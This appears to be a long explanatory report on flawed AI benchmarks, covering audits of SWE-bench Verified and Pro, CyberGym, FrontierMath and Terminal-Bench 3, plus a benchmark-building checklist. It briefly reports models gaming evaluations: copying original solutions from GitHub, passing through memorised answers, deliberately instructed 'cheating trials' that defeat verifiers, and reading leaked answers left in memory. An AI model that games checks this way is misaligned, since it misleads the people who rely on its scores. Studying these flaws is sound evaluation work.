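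OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer put part of the fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent chose another name, or needed no new function, the import fails and Python stops before running any test in the file. The agent then gets a 0 even if its diagrams show the type information correctly.

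The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function missed it. Although the task's description covers only this fault, the pull request also resolved two other issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often made the described repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

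OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole 500-problem benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not extend to all 500 problems, because OpenAI sampled problems that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct work cause such failures. If the rate did extend, 297 problems would be faulty and only 203 sound, so a model scoring 80.9% would have to pass about 200 problems that OpenAI's reviewers would call extremely difficult or impossible. The 16.4% is still a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Faults there are more likely to let bad repairs pass, for example because the tests are too weak.

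*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gave two language models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable repair would pass. In a trial on tasks whose status was already known, the models together flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. On SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 23% of all tasks, 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

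### From faulty tasks to undeserved failures

A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 of the 500 problems. If it fails all 82 that OpenAI found faulty, those make up 86% of its failures. The share that is the task's fault could still be lower, because some of the rejected repairs may have been wrong anyway.

Aggarwal and Hu tested this by regrading 2,186 failed repairs that the top 30 submissions had made on flagged tasks, excluding any that broke existing functions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests wherever they required something the task description didn't specify. They kept a loosened test only if the original repair and previously successful repairs still passed it and the unrepaired code still failed it. Under the loosened tests, 61% of the failed repairs passed.

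That is about 44 extra passes per submission. On average, the submissions had solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so each had failed about 127 tasks. Over-strict tests would then account for roughly 35% of the failures, far below 86%. The two figures describe different sets of systems, and the share of failures due to over-strict tests probably rises as models improve, because better models fail fewer of the sound tasks.

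Even 35% may be too high, since a loosened test can let incomplete work through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed repairs on those tasks then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 passes. In four of the five, the inspected repairs fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its decisions to loosen flagged tests were not fully independent of the original flags.

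### When a pass measures memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. Django introduced this parameter in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 added it after writing in its reasoning that a parameter of this name might have arrived around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it had been given might be older.

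A programmer working on the code at that point could not have looked up the name in the release notes, which didn't exist yet. GPT-5.2 could recall it because its training data came from later. The verifier correctly recorded a pass, since the code did what the tests required. But an equally good programming model would probably have failed if it had not been trained on those release notes, so the score on this task separates models by what they remember about Django.

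Strict tests therefore lower a model's score by rejecting correct solutions, while memorised solutions raise it for the wrong reason. These effects don't cancel evenly across models, because each has seen different training data. Remembering a repository can therefore reverse a ranking, even though it isn't the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

One case can't explain all 31. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent may pass an over-strict test by guessing the missing detail, working it out from the surrounding code, or recalling it. They suggest asking models for the detail with and without access to the code to help separate inference from recall.

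For wider evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could vary its approach. Because it had access to the solutions, a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original Django repair from a fragment of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task description and its repair when given only the task's identifier.

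These probes show that the models had memorised some of the solutions, but not how often they passed only because of this. OpenAI says that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say how much more likely. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each task comes with a human-written list of requirements and the names that new code must use. These lists should have prevented faults like the one in the pylint task. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

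In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and attempted solutions, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

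OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the instruction leaves open.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent can't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check so little that incomplete work passes.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three faults mostly lower them.

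Two footnotes explain that OpenAI had renamed its "narrow tests" category to "overly strict tests" and its "wide tests" category to "underspecified prompts". So the SymPy fault was classed as a problem with the tests in February and, under the new name, is classed as a problem with the instruction, although the task is the same.

Either label is defensible, as with the web-shop spreadsheet saved in a folder that the instruction never names. Deleting the tests for the two unmentioned issues would leave the agent with only the missing root to handle. Adding those issues to the description would require the agent to do everything the original developer did, which is harder. The new name suits a benchmark meant to test all of that work.

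Later repair projects have made opposite choices. Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, refused to, arguing that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures, and instead added the missing facts to the instruction. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developer happened to write the original repair, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

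### What a score of 80.3% can mean if 30% of the tasks are broken

The two numbers alone limit how well the best model can have done on the sound tasks. Let b be the share of broken tasks, x the pass rate on sound tasks and y the pass rate on broken ones. The overall pass rate s is a weighted average:

s = (1 − b)x + by

Solving for x gives x = (s − by)/(1 − b). With s = 0.803 and b = 0.3, x is lowest when the model passes every broken task (y = 1), which gives x = 0.503/0.7, or about 72%. Since x can't exceed 100%, sound tasks contribute at most 70 points to the score of 80.3. At least 10.3 points must therefore come from the broken tasks, which are worth 30 in total, so the model must have passed at least 34% of them.

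The limits change somewhat with the estimate of b. A score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passes out of 731.

| Source of the estimate | Broken tasks | Pass rate on sound tasks | Fewest broken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 73–100% | 56 (28%) |
| OpenAI's rounded 30% | 219 | 72–100% | 75 (34%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 70–100% | 105 (42%) |

Low-coverage tests can explain some of the passes on broken tasks, but not all of them. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) according to the agent review, and in 9.4% (about 69 tasks) according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agent review's figures, or at least 36 by the engineers' figures. Most of those other tasks had faults that should have made a correct solution fail. The model may have guessed, inferred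 or remembered what the tests required, or the reviewers may have overestimated how serious some faults were.

The limits apply to the pass rate, and an agent can pass a sound task without solving it. In one run on SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those tasks. This was a separate run, so the difference can't simply be subtracted from 80.3%.

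### Other counts of the same tasks

An independent auditor reviewed 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Claude and found that the tests were more often too lenient than too strict. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register by invitation without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The lists of requirements also included much that the tests didn't check. In a rarer kind of fault, a project's developers had accidentally made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark used tests copied before the developers noticed the mistake, so an agent that implemented the condition correctly would fail.

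The sampling probably explains part of the disagreement with OpenAI. OpenAI filtered tasks using records of failed attempts, which tend to reveal unfair failures, whereas a random sample includes many tasks that models pass. Leniency is also a matter of degree, since almost any set of tests could check more. In OpenAI's own audit, the engineers named low coverage as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did.

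Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Together, the repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because the only specific change to 223 of the repaired tasks was to their grading files. Some of these changes, for instance, made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. A task can need such a change even if no solution to it was scored wrongly. The category closest to OpenAI's underspecified prompts contains 141 tasks, or 19%.

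A small omission in a task's instructions can make every system fail. One task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. For an application whose name the program couldn't read, the tests expected "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No system passed until Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, after which all five systems passed.

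When an engineer corrected an instruction, Dan and colleagues gave the new text to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the correction only if the second engineer's work passed the tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the final set, failing four. We can't attribute the whole difference between 80.3% and 99.4% to the repairs, because the model and the set of tasks may both have changed. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that the models they tested may have memorised some of the original solutions, which are older than the models.

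Coding tasks can be less faulty than this. *E2E-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification. A judge model examined 744 attempts by four models and attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 of them, or 3.9%. Ignoring those failures would turn only 16 attempts into passes. The judge may have attributed too many failures to the task, because it can overlook a requirement that follows from several parts of a long specification. However, the judge was also one of the four models tested.

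OpenAI says the two older benchmarks have faults because developers wrote the issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, rather than as self-contained exam questions.

### CyberGym and the wrong defect

CyberGym uses 1,507 tasks to measure how well agents can reproduce known security vulnerabilities. In its main setting, the agent gets a description of a defect and the source code of the vulnerable program, and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. The verifier runs that input on the vulnerable version and on a repaired one, and records a pass if only the vulnerable version crashes. This comparison is simple to carry out correctly, but it doesn't identify which defect caused the crash, because the two versions may differ by several repairs.

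Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that 338 tasks (22.4%) contained materials that were inconsistent with one another. They used the crash report behind each task to define the intended defect. A language model classified every task twice, and experts settled the 107 disagreements between the two rounds. In a blind review of 90 tasks on which the rounds had agreed, reviewers overturned two labels.

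In 110 of these, which Ding and Wu call joint mismatches, the description and the selected repair concern the same defect, but the crash report concerns a different one. The agent doesn't see the report, so it can't notice the conflict. In another 205, the supposedly repaired version still contains a defect that fits the description, so an agent can do what the description asks, crash both versions and get a 0.

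Ding and Wu then compared the results of one complete run by the model GLM-5.3. They also calculated a stricter pass rate, which counts a pass only if the input triggers the intended defect.

| Finding about the task | Tasks | Standard pass rate | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Defect remains in the repaired version | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
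| Joint mismatch | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the selected repair is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

If GLM-5.3 had passed the inconsistent tasks at the 90.0% rate it achieved on the others, it would have passed 304 of them instead of 234. The difference of 70 is about a third of its 221 failures. This is a rough estimate of how many failures were the tasks' fault, because the inconsistent tasks might also be harder in other ways. Ding and Wu didn't control for difficulty, project or type of vulnerability, and they didn't repair the tasks and rerun the model.

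The strict rate fixes one problem with the verifier. In tasks with no inconsistency, 39 of the 1,052 standard passes came from inputs that triggered some other defect, so the agent hadn't reproduced the vulnerability described. In the joint mismatches, however, an agent can fail under the strict rate because it followed instructions. If the description points to one defect and the crash report to another, an agent that reproduces the described defect gets a 0. The 34.5% may accurately measure how often the model triggered the intended defect, but it is a poor measure of how well the model reproduces a correctly described defect, and fixing that requires changing the description.

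Nobody has independently validated Ding and Wu's verdicts on which defect an input triggered. More than half came from an automatic comparison of crash reports, and nearly all the rest came from a language model. Ten of the 99 passes that the strict rate excludes lacked enough evidence for a verdict, so some of those inputs may have triggered the intended defect.

### FrontierMath and exact answers

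FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, the hardest of which would take a researcher several days. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, typically a whole number or a formula, and a program checks it. This leaves much less room for dispute than a comparison of two pieces of software, but a flaw in the question or the stored answer can still make the score wrong. For example, 4 can be written as a sum of positive whole numbers in five ways if the order doesn't matter, and in eight ways if it does. If the problem's author means the first but doesn't say so, the program will reject 8, even though the question as written allows it.

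On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The published count doesn't separate badly worded questions from wrong answers in the answer key.

Experts had reviewed each FrontierMath question, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A likely reason the first estimate was much too low is that properly checking such a problem can take nearly as much work as solving it.

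Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. A stable ranking would be expected if the faults affected every model about equally. A wrong stored answer causes every correct solution to be marked wrong. The over-strict coding tests affect models less evenly, because a model can pass them by guessing or remembering a detail. Replacing the original tests with Aggarwal and Hu's loosened ones would change the rank of 28 of the top 30 submissions, although very small changes can reorder submissions with nearly equal scores.

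Physics benchmarks have similar trouble, but more of it comes from the verifier. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts examined 152 failures on three benchmarks built from public sources and blamed the models for only four. On two of the benchmarks, most of the errors came from rule-based grading programs. On the third, 18 of 22 errors came from the benchmark's questions or answers.

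The FrontierMath errors also undermined a claim about the limits of AI. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI estimated that at least 30% of the problems were beyond the models of the time. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for 10% to be cautious, which left 20% that it concluded were probably too hard. With errors in 42% of the problems, faults could in principle account for the entire 30%. They may account for less, because models may already have given the answer key's answer to some of the faulty problems.

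## When every model fails a task, is the task hard or broken?

Benchmark builders want some tasks that no current system can solve, because a benchmark that every model passes can't show whether the next model is better. Terminal-Bench's maintainers asked contributors to version 3.0 for tasks "well beyond the current frontier of model ability" and aimed for the best models to solve at most 30% of the set.

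Keeping only the tasks that every model fails also selects for broken ones. Suppose that of 100 submitted tasks, 10 are impossible because of some fault, 5 are sound but too hard for every current model, and models sometimes pass the other 85. Of the 15 tasks kept, two-thirds are broken, although only a tenth of the submissions were. If better models later solve 3 of the 5 hard tasks, 10 of the remaining 12 are broken. These numbers are invented, but the broken share generally rises as models improve, because they solve more of the sound tasks and none of the impossible ones.

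The most detailed source on real proportions is a September 2026 audit in which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues asked what a pass rate of zero shows about a task.

### The record and the controls

The audit covers a snapshot of Terminal-Bench 3's production record, which shows what contributors submitted and what happened when the maintainers ran it. The snapshot contains 1,081 submissions, 639 tasks with scores, and 28,801 trials, with $105,933 in logged spending on agents. Most of the 639 tasks were only candidates, since the first release of version 3.0 had 74 tasks. The audit's fault rates therefore describe a benchmark under construction and may not hold for the published one.

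The trials are of four kinds:

- In 21,219 ordinary trials, about 33 per task, an agent tried to do the job.
- In 1,605 reference runs, the author's own solution ran and the verifier checked it. A pass shows that the verifier accepts at least one solution, but not that it accepts other correct ones.
- In 1,309 empty-solution runs, the verifier checked a submission with nothing in it. A failure rules out the kind of free pass found in τ-bench, but not cleverer shortcuts.
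- In 4,668 cheating trials, an agent had instructions to pass by any available route. These trials probe what the verifier can be tricked into accepting.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call any pass in an ordinary trial an honest pass. The 125 of 639 tasks on which no agent got an honest pass are the all-fail tasks. Because the definition depends only on the kind of trial, a task would not count as all-fail if an agent in an ordinary trial cheated without being told to and passed.

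### The ordered screen

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each all-fail task through a series of questions and stopped at the first one that settled its label.

1. Does the reference solution fail? If so, the task has a broken reference solution.
2. Did infrastructure, such as a container that would not start, cause at least half of the ordinary failures? If so, infrastructure limited the task.
3. Is there strict evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the verifier? If so, the task is passable only illegitimately.
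4. Is there at least one reference run on record, and did every such run pass? If so, the task is a "certified-unsolved candidate". If not, its solvability is uncertified.

| Outcome | Tasks | What the maintainers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 | Keep it as evidence of what current systems can't do |
| Broken reference solution | 14 | Repair the solution, the verifier or the task |
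| Limited by infrastructure | 8 | Fix the environment before using the score |
| Passable only illegitimately | 4 | Redesign or exclude it |
| Solvability uncertified | 21 | Collect more evidence |

Asking the first question would have caught the impossible river crossings in Apple's study. But a failing reference solution doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents kept solving several tasks after outside changes had broken the tasks' reference solutions. If the reference solution and every model fail, though, there is no evidence that the task can be solved.

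A case meets the third question's strict standard only if the agent left something behind that still defeats the check when the verifier runs, and the auditors can find it without relying on the score. Being able to read the verifier's files doesn't qualify, nor does tampering with something and then undoing the change. Four is therefore best read as a minimum.

Each task gets only one label, even if it has several faults. If a task's reference solution fails and its verifier is also easy to trick, the task counts only among the 14. The table therefore doesn't show how common each fault is. The screen has no separate step for the empty-solution run, but this probably matters little for all-fail tasks. If a verifier accepted an untouched environment, some agents that made no progress would most likely have passed.

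The screen found a specific problem in 26 of the 125 tasks (21%). Adding the 21 uncertified tasks gives 47 (38%), but that isn't a count of broken tasks, because nobody knows whether the uncertified ones are sound.

The leaderboard shows 0% for both `iron-codex` and `pipeline-tied-weights`, but only the `iron-codex` score is any evidence about the agents. Agents made 33 attempts at `iron-codex` without a pass. The reference solution passes, infrastructure did not cause most of the failures, and the median failed attempt produced 275,373 tokens of output, so the agents evidently did a lot of work. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done anything substantial.

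Random infrastructure errors are a poor explanation for those 18 failures. The highest rate of such errors that Anthropic measured on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 5.8%. If they occurred independently at that rate, 18 in a row would practically never happen. Something about the task or its set-up must have failed every time. Even if that were repaired, every agent might still fail at the job itself.

### From 125 tasks to 25

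The number of certified tasks depends on how much evidence certification requires. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues show this by adding one requirement at a time.

| Requirement | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| No honest pass | 125 |
| At least one passing reference run | 85 |
| Infrastructure caused less than half of the failures | 79 |
| No strict evidence of a way to defeat the verifier | 78 |
| At least two reference runs | 25 |

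The largest early drop comes at the reference solution step, where 40 tasks have no passing run on record. These include all 21 uncertified tasks, because the 85 tasks with a passing run are the 78 certified ones and 7 that drop out at the next two steps. A failed run would have put the 21 in the group with broken reference solutions, so they must have no usable reference result. Running each reference solution once might settle many of them.

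The infrastructure requirement removes only six tasks. The threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it to nearby values changes the label of only one to three tasks.

The last step matters much more. Of the 78 certified tasks, 53 had only one reference run. If a verifier accepts the same correct solution only half the time, one reference run would miss the problem half the time, two runs a quarter of the time, and five runs about 3% of the time. Since a reference run needs no AI model, repeating it usually takes little compute compared with 33 agent attempts.

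A reference run can also go out of date, because changes to outside software can make a once-solvable task impossible. Buchanan and colleagues found that cheap AI auditors agreed poorly on which Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks such changes had damaged, and relied on rerunning the reference solution instead.

Even two passing runs of the same solution are incomplete evidence, because both test the same author's approach. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend independently written solutions as stronger evidence, but the archive contains none.

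### What a certified task may still be hiding

The screen doesn't check whether the instruction contains everything the verifier requires. The author's own solution will satisfy a requirement even if the instruction omits it, so the screen could have certified a task like the SWE-Bench Pro one about the ".app" ending.

Certification also doesn't show that agents failed where the task's author intended. They may have spent most of their time installing software and never reached the main problem. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues treat this as a separate question, to be settled by reading what agents did in each attempt. When the record doesn't show where the agent failed, they leave the case unresolved rather than count it as half hard and half broken.

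Some tasks may have a zero solve rate just because agents attempted them too few times. If agents solve a task one time in twenty, 33 independent attempts will all fail about 18% of the time. The 33 attempts also come from agents of different strengths, so the strongest agents may have made only a few of them.

Refusals can also cause every model to fail a task. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks for this reason when they prepared version 4.0. A refusal reflects what a model was trained to refuse, not whether it could do the work. None of the screen's questions detects refusals.

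The labels are also uncertain. On 53 contested trials, a panel of automatic judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority verdict matched the human label only 41 times. Five votes were split, so at least 7 of the 12 mismatches were unanimous. In another check, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues tried to overturn 12 selected labels and failed each time. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and not random.

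Ivan Bercovich, whose guides to writing tasks appeared earlier, is an author of the audit, and Terminal-Bench also thanks him as a senior reviewer for version 3.0. He knows the process well, but the audit is not independent of it. This matters less for the main result, since the audit's failure to certify 47 of 125 tasks hardly makes the benchmark look good. It matters more for the audit's study of rejected submissions, where the reviewers' own decisions are the standard.

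### What the rejected submissions show about pass rates

The maintainers closed 555 submissions without accepting them. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had an AI model read each discussion and name one main reason for the rejection. They compared the average rate of honest passes across these reasons.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 0.64 |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 0.45 |
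| Verifier open to cheating | 0.41 |
| Broken or inconsistent set-up | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified instruction | 0.17 |
| Too hard, or verifier tied to one solution | 0.10 |

Pass rate identifies tasks that are too easy, but below that range it is of very little help in identifying what is wrong. A reviewer who sees a task with a pass rate of 0.17 can't tell whether the instruction is ambiguous, the environment is broken, or the problem is just hard, and each possibility calls for a different response. The average pass rates of the bottom three groups would all have met Terminal-Bench's target of 30% or less.

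A task can also be faulty even if agents sometimes pass it. Tasks with a verifier open to cheating have an average pass rate of 41%, which wouldn't look suspicious. Agents pass even the broken tasks 18% of the time on average, perhaps because an inconsistent set-up works on some attempts. So the audit's focus on tasks that every model fails leaves out many faulty ones.

"Too easy" was the most common reason for rejection, but many of the rejected tasks were not easy. Of the 349 that reached the trial stage, about 42% had a pass rate of 0.2 or less, and only about 31% had one above 0.5. Excluding tasks with clearly defective verifiers raises the first figure to about 45%. Contributors had no trouble producing tasks that agents fail, but found it harder to produce tasks whose failures are informative.

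These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. The AI model read each discussion once and gave only one reason per submission, even when there were several faults, and no experts repeated the work. If the model sometimes confused ambiguous tasks with broken ones, the averages for those two groups would look closer than they really are. The general conclusion doesn't depend on that gap, though, because it requires only that faulty tasks have pass rates in the same range as sound, difficult ones, and they do.

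### Counting tokens instead of passes

Pass rate is also a coarse measure of difficulty among sound tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore tried another measure, the number of output tokens in the shortest honest pass. If that number is 50,000 for one task and 5,000 for another, the first task probably takes more work, even if agents pass both equally often.

They applied this to 346 tasks with at least one honest pass, a working reference solution and no sign of a faulty verifier. They split these by pass rate into 217 harder tasks and 129 "tractable" ones. The shortest pass on each task took a median of 24,829 tokens in the harder group and 12,388 in the tractable group.

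The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the difference between the harder and tractable tasks. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen harder task took more tokens to pass, in its shortest passing run, than a randomly chosen tractable one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that token use was unrelated to the grouping, and 1 would mean that it separated the groups completely. The result was 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.700 to 0.801), so token use and pass rate are related, but in about a quarter of pairs the tractable task took more tokens.

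Lue Chee Lip and colleagues warn that token counts don't measure intrinsic difficulty, since they also depend on how wordy a model is, how it uses tools, and how its harness handles retries. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports nearly equal pass rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, at 34.4% and 33.8%, but Sol used about 50% fewer tokens. That twofold difference is roughly the ratio between the two groups' medians, so a task could look twice as hard only because the wordier model solved it.

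The number of passes also affects this comparison. Agents pass tractable tasks more often, so the cheapest pass on a tractable task is usually the lowest of many costs, while on a harder task it is the lowest of a few. Suppose agents pass one task 26 times and another 3 times, and the passes on both have the same distribution of costs. The cheapest of all 29 passes then belongs to the first task with probability 26/29, or about 90%. If every pair of tasks were like this, the AUC would be about 0.90 with no real difference in cost. Actual costs vary a lot between tasks, which weakens the effect, but the effect could still account for a good part of the 0.750 AUC. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues report no adjustment for it.

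The measure is also unavailable for tasks that every model fails, where builders need it most. It requires finding the honest pass that used the fewest tokens, and these tasks have no honest passes. The tokens used in failed attempts, as on `iron-codex`, show that agents kept working, but an agent can work just as long on an impossible task.

### What happened to other unsolved tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a fault in a task made every agent fail is to repair the task and run the agents again. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues didn't do this, but the earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 included three tasks that no tested agent had solved. Buchanan and colleagues give the pass rates before and after the repair.

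| Task | What the repair changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instruction and tests | 0% | 53.3% |
| `install-windows-3.11` | Instruction and tests | 0% | 23.3% |
| `filter-js-from-html` | Instruction, time limit and memory | 0% | 6.7% |

Terminal-Bench (2026) reports in its release note for the repaired version that no task remained unsolved. So none of the zeros on that benchmark marked a limit of what those agents could do. The third task also shows that a task can be both hard and broken, since agents still failed it more than nine times out of ten after its fault was repaired.

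A separate project found broken tasks at a similar rate. The announcement of Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes a search for difficult tasks in 54 existing benchmarks. The builders started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that leading agents solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. An AI auditor with access to each task's files, tests and past attempts cut these to 307, which 14 human reviewers then examined. The builders report that roughly a third of the hardest candidates were broken. In tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, for example, a supporting program never triggered the events the agent was supposed to respond to, so every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent did.

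That third seems to come from the human stage, after the AI auditor had already removed 1,004 tasks. The share of broken tasks among all 1,311 may therefore be much higher. That share can't be calculated from these numbers, because the auditor was deliberately strict and also rejected tasks whose difficulty lay in details such as decimal precision.

One round of review did not find every defect either. Buchanan and colleagues ran their own auditing system on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index. It flagged 14, and the Harbor team confirmed that 12 of them were defective. The team also examined the unflagged tasks and found more faults, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers. A reference run can't expose a wrong answer if the verifier uses the same answer, and such a task could have counted as certified in the Terminal-Bench 3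 audit.

### What to publish with a score of zero

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose that builders publish evidence with every task that all models fail. Builders should report whether the reference solution passes, an empty solution fails, and agents could reach the tools and environment they needed. They should also check the verifier's integrity without relying on its scores, say whether agents got as far as the difficulty the task claims to test, and state what remains unresolved. The controls are mostly routine, but establishing where agents failed takes far more work. It may need experiments that give agents hints, which the researchers proposed in their audit but did not run.

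Given the numbers above, two additions seem useful. The first is the number of attempts each system made, since zero out of 3 and zero out of 33 are very different results. The second is evidence that the time limit didn't cause the zero. Terminal-Bench's Harbor-Index team first ran each task with a 24-hour limit before setting a three-hour limit for the tasks that every model failed.

A score of zero also applies only to the version of the task that was run. After the period that the audit covers, Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0 and adopted a numbering rule that lets users see which old results still hold. Agents have to run again after a change to a task's instruction, environment or resources, but if only the verifier changes, their earlier work can be regraded because the benchmark saves the files they leave behind. Regrading can therefore correct a zero caused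 by an overly strict verifier. It can't show what the agents would have done with a fact that the instruction left out.

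## Which checks does best-practice guidance require, and what does each catch?

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues turns their two validity conditions into 43 items for builders to check before they release a benchmark. Ten items concern the task, 20 the verifier, and 13 how builders report results. The checklist is good at preventing impossible tasks and leaked answers, but much weaker on solvable tasks that are hard for the wrong reason.

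### How Zhu and colleagues built the checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected 78 benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at academic conferences. They excluded those that need no multistep reasoning or commands, such as plain quiz questions, and based the checklist on 17 agentic ones. They drew the items from good practice in those benchmarks, known faults in them, advice from related fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

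Some items therefore come from mistakes found in earlier benchmarks. For example, the requirement to clear leftover data between runs is based partly on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write code for graphics processors. Researchers had earlier found that the correct results stayed in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

This method favours faults that people had already noticed by early 2025. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and that more capable agents may bring new problems. The NeurIPS 2025 version reports the same main findings in its abstract.

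### The ten task checks

Zhu and colleagues divide task faults into shortcuts and impossible tasks. Several of their checks also reduce irrelevant difficulty, although they don't list it as a separate kind of fault. The last column gives the number of benchmarks, out of the ten they assessed, that failed each check.

| Check | What builders should ensure | What it can catch | Failed by |
|---|---|---|---|
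| T.1 | The task states the versions of its tools | Irrelevant difficulty | 3 |
| T.2 | Outside services stay available, and usage limits don't block agents | Impossible tasks, irrelevant difficulty | 2 |
| T.3 | The run stops or handles the error if a service fails | Impossible tasks, when the cause is an outage | 2 |
| T.4 | Nothing remains from earlier runs | Shortcuts, impossible tasks | 1 |
| T.5 | The agent can't reach the answers | Shortcuts | 2 |
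| T.6 | The environment doesn't change after release | Impossible tasks, irrelevant difficulty | 1 |
| T.7 | Someone has verified the stored answers | Tasks that no correct answer can pass | 2 |
| T.8 | Someone has verified the set-up and that each task is solvable | Impossible tasks, some underspecified ones | 2 |
| T.9 | A reference solver completes every task | Impossible tasks | 4 |
| T.10 | Someone has inspected outliers in pilot runs | Shortcuts, impossible tasks, sometimes irrelevant difficulty | 2 |

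If a task doesn't say which version of Python is installed (T.1), an agent may write code for the wrong one. This is rarely a serious problem, since a good programmer would check. Zhu and colleagues passed the security benchmark Cybench on T.1 because its agents can look up the versions themselves.

T.3 stops the benchmark from recording a service outage as the agent's failure, so the score is protected even when the outage makes the task temporarily impossible. T.3 does not prevent the outage itself.

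Leftover data (T.4) can help or harm an agent. In BIRD, the benchmark of database queries, agents can change the database, and nobody resets it between runs. If one agent deletes a row, the next agent's correct query may return the wrong result.

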